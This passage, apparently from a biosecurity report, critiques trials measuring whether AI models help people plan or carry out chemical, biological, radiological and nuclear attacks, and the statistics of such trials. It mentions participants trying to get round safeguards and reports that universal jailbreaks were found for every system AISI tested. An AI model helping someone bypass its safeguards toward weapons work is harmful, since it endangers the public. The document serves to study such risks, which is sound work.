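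The larger gain for biologists doesn't show that experts benefit more than students, because the two groups used different versions of the model. OpenAI saw students spend a fair amount of time trying to get round the safeguards. Some of the gain in completeness may also come from writing habits, since models write long answers, while a person who finds a relevant detail on a website may not bother to copy it down.

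### Larger gains from later models

Anthropic ran a trial in 2024 with 30 experts and its Claude 3 model. In an appendix on earlier studies, Gupta and colleagues record no significant uplift from it. In the company's 2025 trial, which had a different result, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had eight to ten people, hired through two contractors, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for any of the other six developers it reviewed.

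The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, and the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that people with these models had substantially fewer critical failures. The company released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution.

Anthropic presents this as an update to the RAND result and attributes it to better models. That may be right, but the studies also differed in other ways. Anthropic's participants used a model that didn't refuse, they planned only how to acquire a weapon rather than a whole attack, and different graders scored them with a different rubric. The gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 is more direct evidence that the model matters, because the task and the rubric were the same for both. But each group had only eight to ten people,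 so one or two strong participants could account for a good part of the gap.

Anthropic reported a later trial, in virology, in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes its tests of the model. According to *Section 2*, a summary of that card, average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for people using Mythos Preview as an agent that can carry out steps by itself. Participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

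Dividing 0.68 by 0.27 gives about 2.5, almost the same ratio as for Opus 4 a year earlier. The two trials set different tasks, so the similar ratios don't show that the models had stopped improving. The ratio also depends heavily on the control group's average. If that had been 0.20, the same 0.68 would have given a ratio of 3.4.

These ratios compare average scores, whereas the risk ratio p₁/p₀ compares chances of success. A plan can earn two-thirds of the marks and still be certain to fail. If a critical failure is an error that would stop the attack, a plan with four of them has no more chance of success than a plan with seven. Someone with only four errors left may be more likely to fix them all, but a planning trial ends before anyone can observe this.

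### Amazon's study of four kinds of weapon

OpenAI ended its 2024 study by saying researchers needed a way to decide how large an effect would be meaningful. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, proposed a rule and applied it to a pre-release model in one of the largest planning studies so far. They invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants, divided among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios.

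Each participant played a fictional attacker. The researchers had already chosen the weapon material, the target and the budget, so the study could not detect help with those choices. In the nuclear scenario, the task was to acquire and smuggle material, and nobody planned an attack with it. Participants belonged to one of three groups:

- crossover: six hours of planning with a traditional search engine, then four hours on a second day revising the plan with the model
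- control-only: one day of planning with the search engine
- treatment-only: one day of planning with the model from the start

Gupta and colleagues used these groups to measure two effects. Generative uplift is how much the model helps someone create a plan from scratch. They measured it by comparing the treatment-only plans with all the first-day plans from the other two groups (45 plans against 92 in the chemical scenario). Revisionist uplift is how much the model helps someone improve an existing plan. They measured it by comparing each crossover participant's second-day plan with the same person's first-day plan.

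Before the plans went to the experts, facilitators removed remarks that would have revealed the use of a model. Two technical experts scored each plan for the accuracy, completeness and likely success of every stage. Two operational experts, who knew about terrorism, organised crime or law enforcement, judged whether the attacker would get through each stage without being stopped. Both panels also estimated the chance that the whole plan would deliver the weapon and, except in the nuclear scenario, cause mass casualties. If two experts on a panel differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale or 30 percentage points on a probability estimate, another expert also scored the plan. Each plan therefore received four to six ratings, which the researchers averaged.

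Under their rule, the model gives material uplift if at least one measure shows a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons and is at least 10% of the scale (one point out of ten, or ten percentage points). That measure must meet both conditions in both the generative and revisionist comparisons.

In OpenAI's older study, biologists gained 0.88 points on a scale from 1 to 10, or 9.8% of the range, just short of the 10% that the second test requires. In RAND's older study, 10% of the range would have been 0.8 points, but Mouton and colleagues could detect only differences of about one point or more. They could therefore have missed an improvement that Amazon's rule would count as large enough.

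### Results by domain

Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain, where people who planned with the model from the start did significantly better on technical measures. They found none in the biological or nuclear domains. In the chemical domain, the model improved existing plans on operational measures, which came near the threshold, but there was no technical uplift. In at least one domain, the generative and revisionist comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions, so a study that made only one comparison could have missed the change shown by the other.

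The experts also rated the expertise of the instruction as equal to or better than an expert's in 69% of chemical cases, 68% of radiological, 26% of nuclear and 19% of biological. These ratings cover only work done with the model and have no control group, so chemical instruction could score about as high as radiological even though the chemical domain had no confirmed uplift.

After the study, Amazon added training data and filters aimed at the problems it had found. In a follow-up test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Gupta and colleagues don't report how many people took part in that test, which matters because a smaller group makes statistical significance harder to reach.

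### Weak points in the comparison

The revisionist comparison has no proper control, because crossover participants returned for a second day with the model and nobody returned for a second day without it. Four more hours and a fresh look would improve many plans even without the model. Suppose that a second day adds six percentage points to a plan's estimated chance of success and the model adds five. The study would measure an effect of eleven points, which exceeds the ten-point threshold, even though the model contributed only five. To separate the two effects, some control participants would have to return and revise their plans with the search engine.

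The generative comparison is better because it compares first-day plans with other first-day plans, but it still depends on the groups being alike. Gupta and colleagues call their study a randomised controlled trial in a table, but their description of the method mentions only an attempt to balance the groups by experience with language models. It doesn't explain how participants were randomly assigned. In the radiological domain, the only one with confirmed uplift, the treatment-only group had 35 people and the other two had 43 and 42. If weaker participants were more likely to drop out of the smaller group, the model would look more helpful than it was. Nothing in the study shows that this happened, but a count of the people who left each group would have resolved the question.

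It is also unclear whether the group with the model could use the search engine too. In the description, the group without the model had the search engine "instead". If the group with the model had only the model, the study compared two tools, but a real attacker could use both.

The experts weren't told which group wrote each plan, but they may sometimes have been able to tell. Removing a remark about a chatbot doesn't remove the chatbot's writing style, and an expert who has read dozens of plans may learn to recognise it. The researchers could have tested this by asking the experts to guess which plans came from people with the model and checking whether they did better than chance. The researchers did reduce the advantage of long answers by telling the technical experts not to penalise plans written as short bullet points.

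### How much the expert scores can bear

Nobody carried out any of the plans, so every likelihood is an expert's projection. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it unavoidable in this kind of research. The two panels' estimates of the chance that the biological plans written with the model would cause mass casualties show how uncertain such projections are. The technical experts' average was 2.6%, and the operational experts' was 19.6%. Both panels answered the same question about the same plans, so at least one was far off. The historical record doesn't support the higher figure, since none of the 89 biological plots with an apparent intent to release an agent in the database the researchers used caused 100 or more casualties.

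If the experts overrate all plans equally, a comparison between groups can still show which group's plans are better. The estimated size of the effect may still be wrong, and no later event will correct it.

Neither the main text nor the appendices report an agreement coefficient, such as Cohen's kappa, or how often the experts differed enough to need another rating. Two experts could differ by 29 percentage points, almost three times the shift that the rule treats as material, without triggering another rating. Random disagreement matters less when researchers average over dozens of plans, but it still makes a real effect harder to detect. Without a measure of agreement, readers can't tell whether the biological result arose because the model didn't help or because the ratings were too noisy to show that it did.

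The 10% test also cannot be passed when the estimated chance with the model is below 10%. The technical experts' average for biological mass casualties with the model was 2.6%, so the difference could not have reached ten points even if the control group had scored zero. Even a tripling of the estimated chance, from 0.9% to 2.6%, would have failed the test on that measure. The technical estimates for delivering the biological weapon (7%) and the nuclear material (8% to 9%) were also too low to pass. Other measures could have passed, including accuracy and the operational experts' estimates of the same outcomes, which averaged between 14% and 25%.

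### Keywords and cut-offs

Gupta and colleagues set criteria for material uplift, expert-level instruction, practical scientific instruction and reliability. They say that uplift requires meeting all of these criteria, and only the radiological domain met them all.

The researchers used a keyword search to decide whether the model had given practical instruction. From 50 instructional and 25 non-instructional exchanges, they picked out words typical of instruction, such as "procedure" or "steps". They also listed scientific terms, including units and the names of weapon agents. A conversation counted if at least one of the model's responses contained a word from each list. Nearly any conversation would pass this test, even one where the model refused but named the agent and mentioned a "process". The criterion required more than 70% of the plans to have such a conversation behind them. The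 results were between 96% and 97.8% in all four domains, so the criterion did not distinguish between them.

The researchers chose the 70% figure, and the 10% cut-off for expert-level instruction, in discussion with experts. They say they set their criteria before collecting data but don't mention a public registration that would let others confirm it. Every domain passes the 10% cut-off for expert-level instruction, but the biological and nuclear domains would fail at 30%. It is also unclear whether the percentage counts plans or conversations, because the researchers write in one place that experts rated plans and in another that they rated conversations.

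Several smaller inconsistencies make the study harder to check:

- The conclusion mentions 67 experts, but the method section lists 46 technical and 32 operational ones, which makes 78. The difference is 11, the number of technical experts listed for the radiological domain and again for the nuclear. The study says that these two panels largely coincided, so it probably counted the same people twice.
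- The group sizes in the results table add up to 531 participants, four more than the stated 527.
- The text applies the 70% cut-off to practical instruction, while a note under the results table attaches it to reliability. No domain would have passed a 70% test of reliability.
- Material uplift has one criterion number in the main definition and another in two other tables, perhaps left over from an earlier draft.

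None of these changes a score. The note about reliability could mislead a reader who looks only at the table, though.

Seven of the eleven authors worked at Amazon when they did the research, and Amazon chose the model, which the study doesn't name. A developer has reasons to prefer a rule that its model can pass. Amazon did report a failure in one domain, and gave enough detail for outsiders to find the problems described here. Still, an independent group could have picked a different model or set a stricter rule.

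### What other rules would have concluded

The radiological verdict depends on how one reads the rule. As written, the rule requires uplift in both comparisons, but the text describes significant radiological uplift only in the generative one, and the recommendations in the appendix also refer only to generative uplift. Based on that description, a strict reading would give no material uplift in any domain. If uplift in either comparison were enough, the radiological domain would show material uplift, though the study's summary puts it only slightly above the threshold. A somewhat lower cut-off might add the chemical domain.

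The reliability criterion leaves even more room for choice. Gupta and colleagues averaged each panel's estimates for plans written with the model, then compared the lower of the two averages with how often real plots had succeeded. Of 387 chemical plots, about 55% led to the use of an agent and 3% caused at least 100 casualties. No biological or radiological plot had caused that many, so the researchers used smaller attacks instead and set cut-offs of 4% for biological plots and 2% for radiological ones. If they had used the true figure of zero, any plan with some chance of mass casualties would have passed.

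Using the lower panel guards against false alarms. Someone more worried about missing a danger could reasonably average the two panels. The table applies different rules to the study's results. The second figure in each bracket is the cut-off.

| Rule | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift, as the study reports it | no | no | yes | no |
| Expert-level instruction | yes (69%; 10%) | yes (19%; 10%) | yes (68%; 10%) | yes (26%; 10%) |
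| Chance of delivery, lower panel | no (11%; 55%) | no (7%; 26%) | yes (23%; 7%) | no (8%; 17%) |
| Chance of mass casualties, lower panel | yes (11%; 3%) | no (2.6%; 4%) | yes (21%; 2%) | not scored |
| Chance of mass casualties, average of panels | yes (15%; 3%) | yes (11%; 4%) | yes (21%; 2%) | not scored |

The radiological domain is the best-supported concern because it passes every rule in the table. The biological domain, which the researchers called the least worrying, passes or fails depending on whether one trusts the technical experts or weights both panels equally. Only the rule in the first row measures uplift, because the others don't use the control group. A government that cares about how dangerous a plan is in absolute terms might still want the other rules.

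The historical cut-offs also set the lowest bar for the weapons that attackers have most often failed to use. A radiological plan needs only a 7% chance of delivery to count as reliable, while a chemical plan with a 50% chance would not count. This makes sense for detecting when plans made with a model do better than past attacks, but not for finding the plans most likely to hurt people.

Readers can work out these alternatives because the study reports its averages and cut-offs. To apply another rule to material uplift itself, outsiders would need the scores of each plan, both those written with the model and those written without it. Researchers could publish those scores without publishing the plans.

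## Does help on paper carry over to practical work?

A good plan only helps an attacker who can carry it out, and the planning studies didn't test that step. For a biological weapon, much of that step is laboratory work. Some researchers test for uplift in this work by asking people and models questions about it on a computer, and others by having untrained people work in a laboratory with and without a model. The computer tests show large gains, but the gains were small and uncertain in the one large laboratory trial published so far.

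### Tests on a computer

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about failed experiments in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. The questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio developed. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on parts of this test, while the latest models, working alone, score 55% to 61%.

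Scores like these don't show whether an untrained person could make use of the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, worked through written and multiple-choice questions over two months, using models for some questions and only the internet for others. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. Most did a single longer task, either with models or without. People with models could switch between several, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

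The novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. After statistical adjustment, their accuracy was just over 17%, compared with about 5% for the internet-only group. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which differs from the risk ratio p₁/p₀. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

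odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

The ratio of the two accuracies is only about 3.5. An odds ratio is close to a risk ratio (the ratio of the success rates) only when success is rare. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of the internet-only group of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, the rate with a model would be 54%, and the risk ratio would be 2.7.

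The ratios in Zhang and colleagues' study are also large because the internet-only novices scored so low. On several tests, participants had to judge every statement in a list correctly to get credit. Someone guessing at random would get a list of four right about 6% of the time, and longer lists less often. The internet-only novices scored 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so they may have done little better than chance.

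Novices with models scored 27.7% on that test, above the experts' 22.2%, and they beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had no model and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The result suggests that a novice with a model can answer questions about as well as an expert without one, though an expert with a model might do better than either.

Models didn't help with a long virology design exercise, where novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Both groups had received a research paper that described the underlying method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this turned a search for information into an exercise in reading. If so, much of the models' advantage on other tasks may have come from finding the right source. (The researchers also left out part of the instructions by accident, so the result is less reliable than the others.)

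### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The first laboratory studies were tiny. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine genetic-engineering procedure, some with a reasoning model and some with only the internet. The results favoured the model but were not statistically significant. Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people. Groups this small can show very little. If participants are split evenly and three succeed, all three will be in the model group by chance 7% of the time with eight participants and 8% with ten, even if the model makes no difference.

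The research non-profit Active Site then ran a randomised controlled trial with 153 people, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Filters blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the second group. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models beforehand.

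Participants attempted five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together these imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the researchers chose a low-risk virus that cannot replicate by itself. Staff gave participants only the goal of each task, so participants had to find a method, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as time allowed.

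The trial avoided several weaknesses of the planning studies. Laboratory measurements, rather than expert opinion, decided whether a sample passed, so the result doesn't depend on agreement between raters. Two couriers collected the samples and shuffled those from both groups together, so the assessors didn't know who had used a model. The researchers also registered in advance that their main outcome would be completion of the "core sequence" of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. They lowered the pass mark for virus production after the sessions had ended, but before they knew which results belonged to which group.

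The table shows the share of each group that succeeded. The rates for single tasks are from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary of the trial.

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
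| Core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with models and five without. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62 (P = 0.759). This surprised many experts, who had expected a larger effect, but with so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of completion.

Cell culture gave the clearest sign of help: 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059). The researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit, and a two-sided test would give about 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). Leaving out people who dropped out can bias a comparison, but the two groups lost almost the same number, 13 and 12. People with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average.

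If success at each core task were independent of success at the others, multiplying the success rates would give the share of participants who completed them all, about 2% in the group with models and 1% in the group without. The actual shares were much higher. One reason is that participants had to pass cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Another is probably that the same able people did well at every task, with or without a model.

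### Pooling the tasks and counting the steps

Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. It estimates the effect on each task partly from results on the other tasks, and it allows for differences in ability between participants. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated risk ratio was 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The estimated probability that language models help at all was about 86%.

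The same analysis gave a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, even though the raw ratio was 0.79, because better results on other tasks raised the estimate. Using results from other tasks this way is reasonable if models help with all the tasks to a similar degree, but the cloning results give some reason to doubt that they do.

The researchers also divided the later four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them, all but the final step of molecular cloning. (Active Site gives the figure as 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a group in which more people start tends to stay ahead, and more people in the group with models did start.

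A model that helps more people get started could still raise the number of attempts outside a trial. These participants received hourly pay and a bonus for staying to the end, whereas someone working alone might give up after failing to work out where to begin.

### Hands-on skill or bad advice?

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites the 4.16 figure from the computer tests alongside the Active Site trial, and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. That is plausible, but the headline numbers make the gap look larger than it is. The 4.16 is an odds ratio and the trial's 1.42 is a risk ratio, and a ratio can be much larger when the baseline is low. Models raised accuracy on the computer tests by about 12 percentage points and success at cell culture by 13.5, although the second figure could be partly chance. It is harder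 to explain why models made no visible difference to cloning or to the core sequence.

The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice more than reading. For example, someone can read how to keep a sample sterile and still contaminate it. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos let them see how a technique is done.

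However, tacit knowledge doesn't explain the pattern across tasks very well. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, so the researchers expected it to be hard for novices. Yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it, and models seemed to help most on this task. Cloning starts with a design problem that a person can solve on a computer, and it was the only task on which the group with models did worse.

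In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND used the participants' chat logs and notebooks to find out what had gone wrong. Of the 77 people with access to models, 60 requested materials for the cloning task. The original analysis counted 56 of these requests as correct, but many people had also asked for wrong materials. According to their notebooks, only 29 people used a workable design in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded.

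This changes the estimate of how hard the practical part was. Twelve of 56 people succeeded (21%), but among the 29 with a workable design the rate was 41%, still less than half. If all 60 had begun with a workable design and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task. That is a third of the group with models, compared with the 16% who did. The true figure would probably be lower, since people who got the design right may also have been better at the practical work.

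These counts cover only the people with models, so they don't show whether people searching the web made fewer design errors. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, though people with models made their first requests sooner. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told reporters that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times. A wrong answer loses one mark on a test, but it can set a novice back days in a laboratory, because they may not discover the mistake until the experiment fails.

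The participants also got less help from the models than the models could give, a problem known as poor elicitation. In the laboratory, 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture to them. The problem also affected the computer tests, which required no manual skill. On one molecular biology test, Zhang and colleagues' novices scored 25.3% with models, while models alone scored 49.2%. The novices would often have done better by copying the model's answer. But in the cloning task, copying might have meant following a bad design, and novices have little basis for telling when to trust a model.

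Using a model more doesn't necessarily help. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used models and their success at cell culture. In AISI's own laboratory studies, however, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Neither finding shows what caused the success, because participants chose how much to use the model. Diligent people may ask more questions, but so may people whose experiments keep failing.

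The computer tests also leave out work that a novice in a laboratory would have to do, which is to notice that something is wrong and describe it to the model. In the test questions, an expert has already noticed the problem, selected the relevant facts and described them in the correct terms, and the right answer is often among the options. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) acknowledges that tests using charts and images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. The company's new test has 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. It should be more realistic, but it still measures what an AI agent can do rather than what a novice can do with its help.

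### Are novices the right people to test?

Some critics of the trial argue that experts are the greater concern. A trained biologist needs less help to succeed, can ask better questions and is more likely to recognise a wrong answer. If a model multiplied everyone's chance of success by 1.4, a novice's chance might go from 7% to about 10%, and a trained person's from 40% to 56%. Twenty attempts by trained people would then produce 3.2 extra successes, more than the 2.8 from 100 attempts by novices.

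But there are far more novices than experts, and models may not help experts by the same factor, because an expert already knows much of what a model could explain. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. The report concerns ordinary research and is not a controlled comparison.

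The Active Site trial can't settle how much models help experts, because nobody in it had much experience in biology. Among its participants, prior experience made no detectable difference to how much models helped with cell culture. Active Site says the same method could work for other skill levels, such as doctoral students, and for chemical synthesis. No public laboratory trial appears to have measured uplift for experts.

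### Safety filters

The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. A novice using a product with classifiers might therefore get less help than the trial's participants could. Turning the classifiers off still made sense for measuring capability, since a determined attacker may get around them or use an open model that has none.

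It is unclear how easily a novice could bypass a model's safeguards. AISI says that in every system it has tested, it has found a universal jailbreak, a way of bypassing safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request. Its experts took ten minutes to find one for one system and more than seven hours for another that came out six months later. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants who had access to models did not indicate that safeguards had caused them difficulty. The researchers conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse in realistic situations. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because participants may have met refusals without mentioning them. Biology test questions are also easier to present as innocent than a request for help with a weapon.

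### Results from newer models

The trial tested models from mid-2025. Participants received GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, too late for either to have much effect. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the cloning task, and that they give better answers to badly written questions. If so, a new trial could find more uplift.

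*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests whether models can design complete cloning experiments, gives a less optimistic picture of their abilities. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and passed 27.0% of the time on protocol development. Given ten attempts at each of 50 protocol tasks, it solved 36 at least once. If every attempt had an independent 27% chance of success, it would have solved about 48, so some tasks seem to be beyond the model however often it tries. For the rest, the user has to recognise which attempt is correct, which is difficult for novices.

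Both findings can be true, because the cloning task in the Active Site trial was simpler than most real cloning work. A model may now get that task right and still fail on harder designs.

Newer models would have to be much better than those of mid-2025 to match some published assumptions. Righetti, another senior author of the trial, had earlier assumed an elevenfold increase in the share of science and engineering graduates able to do the laboratory work. That increase is far outside the trial's interval for a typical task. But the assumption concerned a future system and a more educated group, so the trial doesn't refute it.

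As of late November 2026, no controlled laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to be public. The closest published evidence falls short in different ways:

- AISI says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that it hopes to publish more. Its report came out in December 2025, before the 2026 models, and gives neither success rates nor a comparison with an internet-only group.
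- Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, using either the developer's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. Nobody did any laboratory work, and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's combined score. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.
- Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test of how much of a laboratory workflow an OpenAI model could carry out by itself. The laboratory was a simulation, and there were no novices in it.

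Active Site plans to repeat its trial. Until it or someone else publishes new results, claims about what 2026 models can do for a novice in a laboratory are extrapolations from computer tests and from a trial of older models.

### Why nobody can run a trial for shootings

A randomised trial of dangerous behaviour needs a harmless substitute for the act. Active Site used a virus that cannot replicate. Researchers studying cyberattacks can use practice exercises. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one such trial, commissioned by AISI, with 157 participants. Shootings and stabbings have no good substitute. Volunteers could plan an attack on paper, but planning is seldom the main obstacle to an attack that needs little skill. Volunteers would also have no violent intent, so the trial couldn't measure whether a chatbot strengthens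 or weakens it.

Researchers could not ethically recruit people who intend to carry out an attack and give half of them a chatbot. They would have to intervene as soon as anyone seemed likely to act, so they would never observe the outcome they wanted to measure.

Such attacks are also too rare to study in a trial. Suppose one person in a million would commit an attack in a given year, and access to a chatbot raises this to 1.5 in a million. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, a trial would need nearly 80 million people in each group for a year. A company could instead randomly assign users to different versions of its chatbot and measure something more common, such as whether people who mention violence go on to contact a helpline. But some users would then get the version the company expected to be worse, and contacting a helpline is only loosely related to whether someone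 commits an attack.

The remaining evidence comes from documented attacks and chat logs. Tech Against Terrorism's count of more than 30 cases shows that attackers use AI. Such counts will grow as more people use chatbots, even if chatbots have no effect on violence. For example, if half of young adults use a chatbot, about half of young adult attackers will have used one.

A better study would compare attackers with similar people who didn't attack. It would need private chatbot conversations, most of which only AI companies hold. Even if attackers had asked chatbots many more questions about violence, this wouldn't show that the answers influenced them, because someone already planning an attack has a reason to ask.

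Chat logs from a single case may show investigators whether the person had a plan before the conversation began, and whether the plan changed after a particular answer. If the plan changed, the answer is more likely to have mattered, but the person might have made the same change after a web search or a conversation with a friend. Investigators also mostly read the logs of people who went on to attack, and rarely those of people whom a chatbot talked out of attacking.

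## How precise can an estimate of uplift be?

In Active Site's laboratory trial, 4 of 77 novices with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 who had only the internet. The risk ratio was 0.79, so the group with models did slightly worse. Because only nine people completed the sequence, the estimate can change a lot by chance. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

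The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true ratio. In practice, people read the interval as the range of effects compatible with the data. Here, that range runs from the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

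### What the result rules out

Hong and colleagues also report the result as a difference of −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9. They had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without models and 40.4% with them, a difference of 21.6 points and a ratio of 2.15. The data rule out a difference that large but not a ratio that large, because far fewer people finished than the researchers expected. When very few people succeed, doubling the success rate adds only a few points.

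"No significant uplift" therefore means only that the data are compatible with no effect. To show that uplift is small, the whole interval has to lie below some limit that counts as small. The trial shows that uplift is below ten percentage points, the cut-off in Amazon's planning study, because its interval ends at 6.9 points. It doesn't rule out a doubling of the success rate, because the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62. Ten points is also a generous limit for such a hard task, since it would allow the success rate to rise from 6.6% to 16.6%.

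Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. This conclusion is well supported if "substantially" means an increase of ten or twenty percentage points, but not if it means that twice as many novices complete the procedures.

### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For two success rates, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

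n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. The square brackets measure how much the two rates would vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 320

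The table applies the formula to other effects. The last column uses 2.81 instead of 1.96, for a stricter test at the 0.5% level. These figures are calculated with a normal approximation, which is rough when few people succeed. Exact tests usually need somewhat larger groups.

| Success without a model | Success with a model | People per group, 5% test | People per group, 0.5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
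| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 3,900 |
| 6.6% | 9.4% (ratio 1.42) | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% (ratio 2) | 320 | 540 |
| 6.6% | 21.6% (15 points) | 80 | 140 |
| 20% | 40% (ratio 2) | 80 | 130 |
| 55.3% | 68.8% (as in cell culture) | 200 | 340 |

Active Site's study had about 76 people per group. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few completions, the study had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

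A trial this small can also exaggerate the effects it detects. Five people in the internet group succeeded, so at least 13 of the 77 people with models would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant on the researchers' test. That would be about 2.6 times the internet group's success rate. If access to models had truly doubled the success rate, any significant result with that control group would have overstated the effect.

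Recruiting more people would make the estimate more precise, but each participant in the trial could spend 156 hours in the laboratory, so 640 participants would need about 100,000 hours. Running them in batches would take longer, and the models would be out of date by the end. Researchers could instead set an easier task, although easier tasks are less like making a weapon. If 20% of people succeed without a model, 80 people per group are enough to detect a doubling of the success rate.

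### Getting more information from the same people

Researchers can also record how far each person got. A study that records only success counts someone who completed four of five steps the same as someone who never started. From their step-by-step records, Hong and colleagues estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. But p₁ stays the same if a model helps many more people reach the last step and all of them fail there.

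Pooling tasks is a second way to get more from the data. In a Bayesian hierarchical model of the general kind that Hong and colleagues used, the log-odds that person i succeeds at task j (the logarithm of the odds) are:

aⱼ + bᵢ + θⱼ × (1 if the person has models, 0 if not)

Here aⱼ reflects how easy the task is, bᵢ is the person's ability, and θⱼ is the effect of model access on that task. The analysis assumes that the effects θⱼ all come from one distribution, whose mean and spread it estimates from the data. If the estimated spread is small, the analysis pulls each task's estimate towards the mean, moving the least precise estimates furthest.

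The gain in precision is large. For the core sequence, the upper end of the ordinary interval is 11 times the lower end. In the pooled analysis, the interval runs from 0.69 to 2.35, so the upper end is only 3.4 times the lower. On a logarithmic scale that is about half the width, which would otherwise take almost four times as many participants. (The comparison is rough, since one interval is classical and the other Bayesian.)

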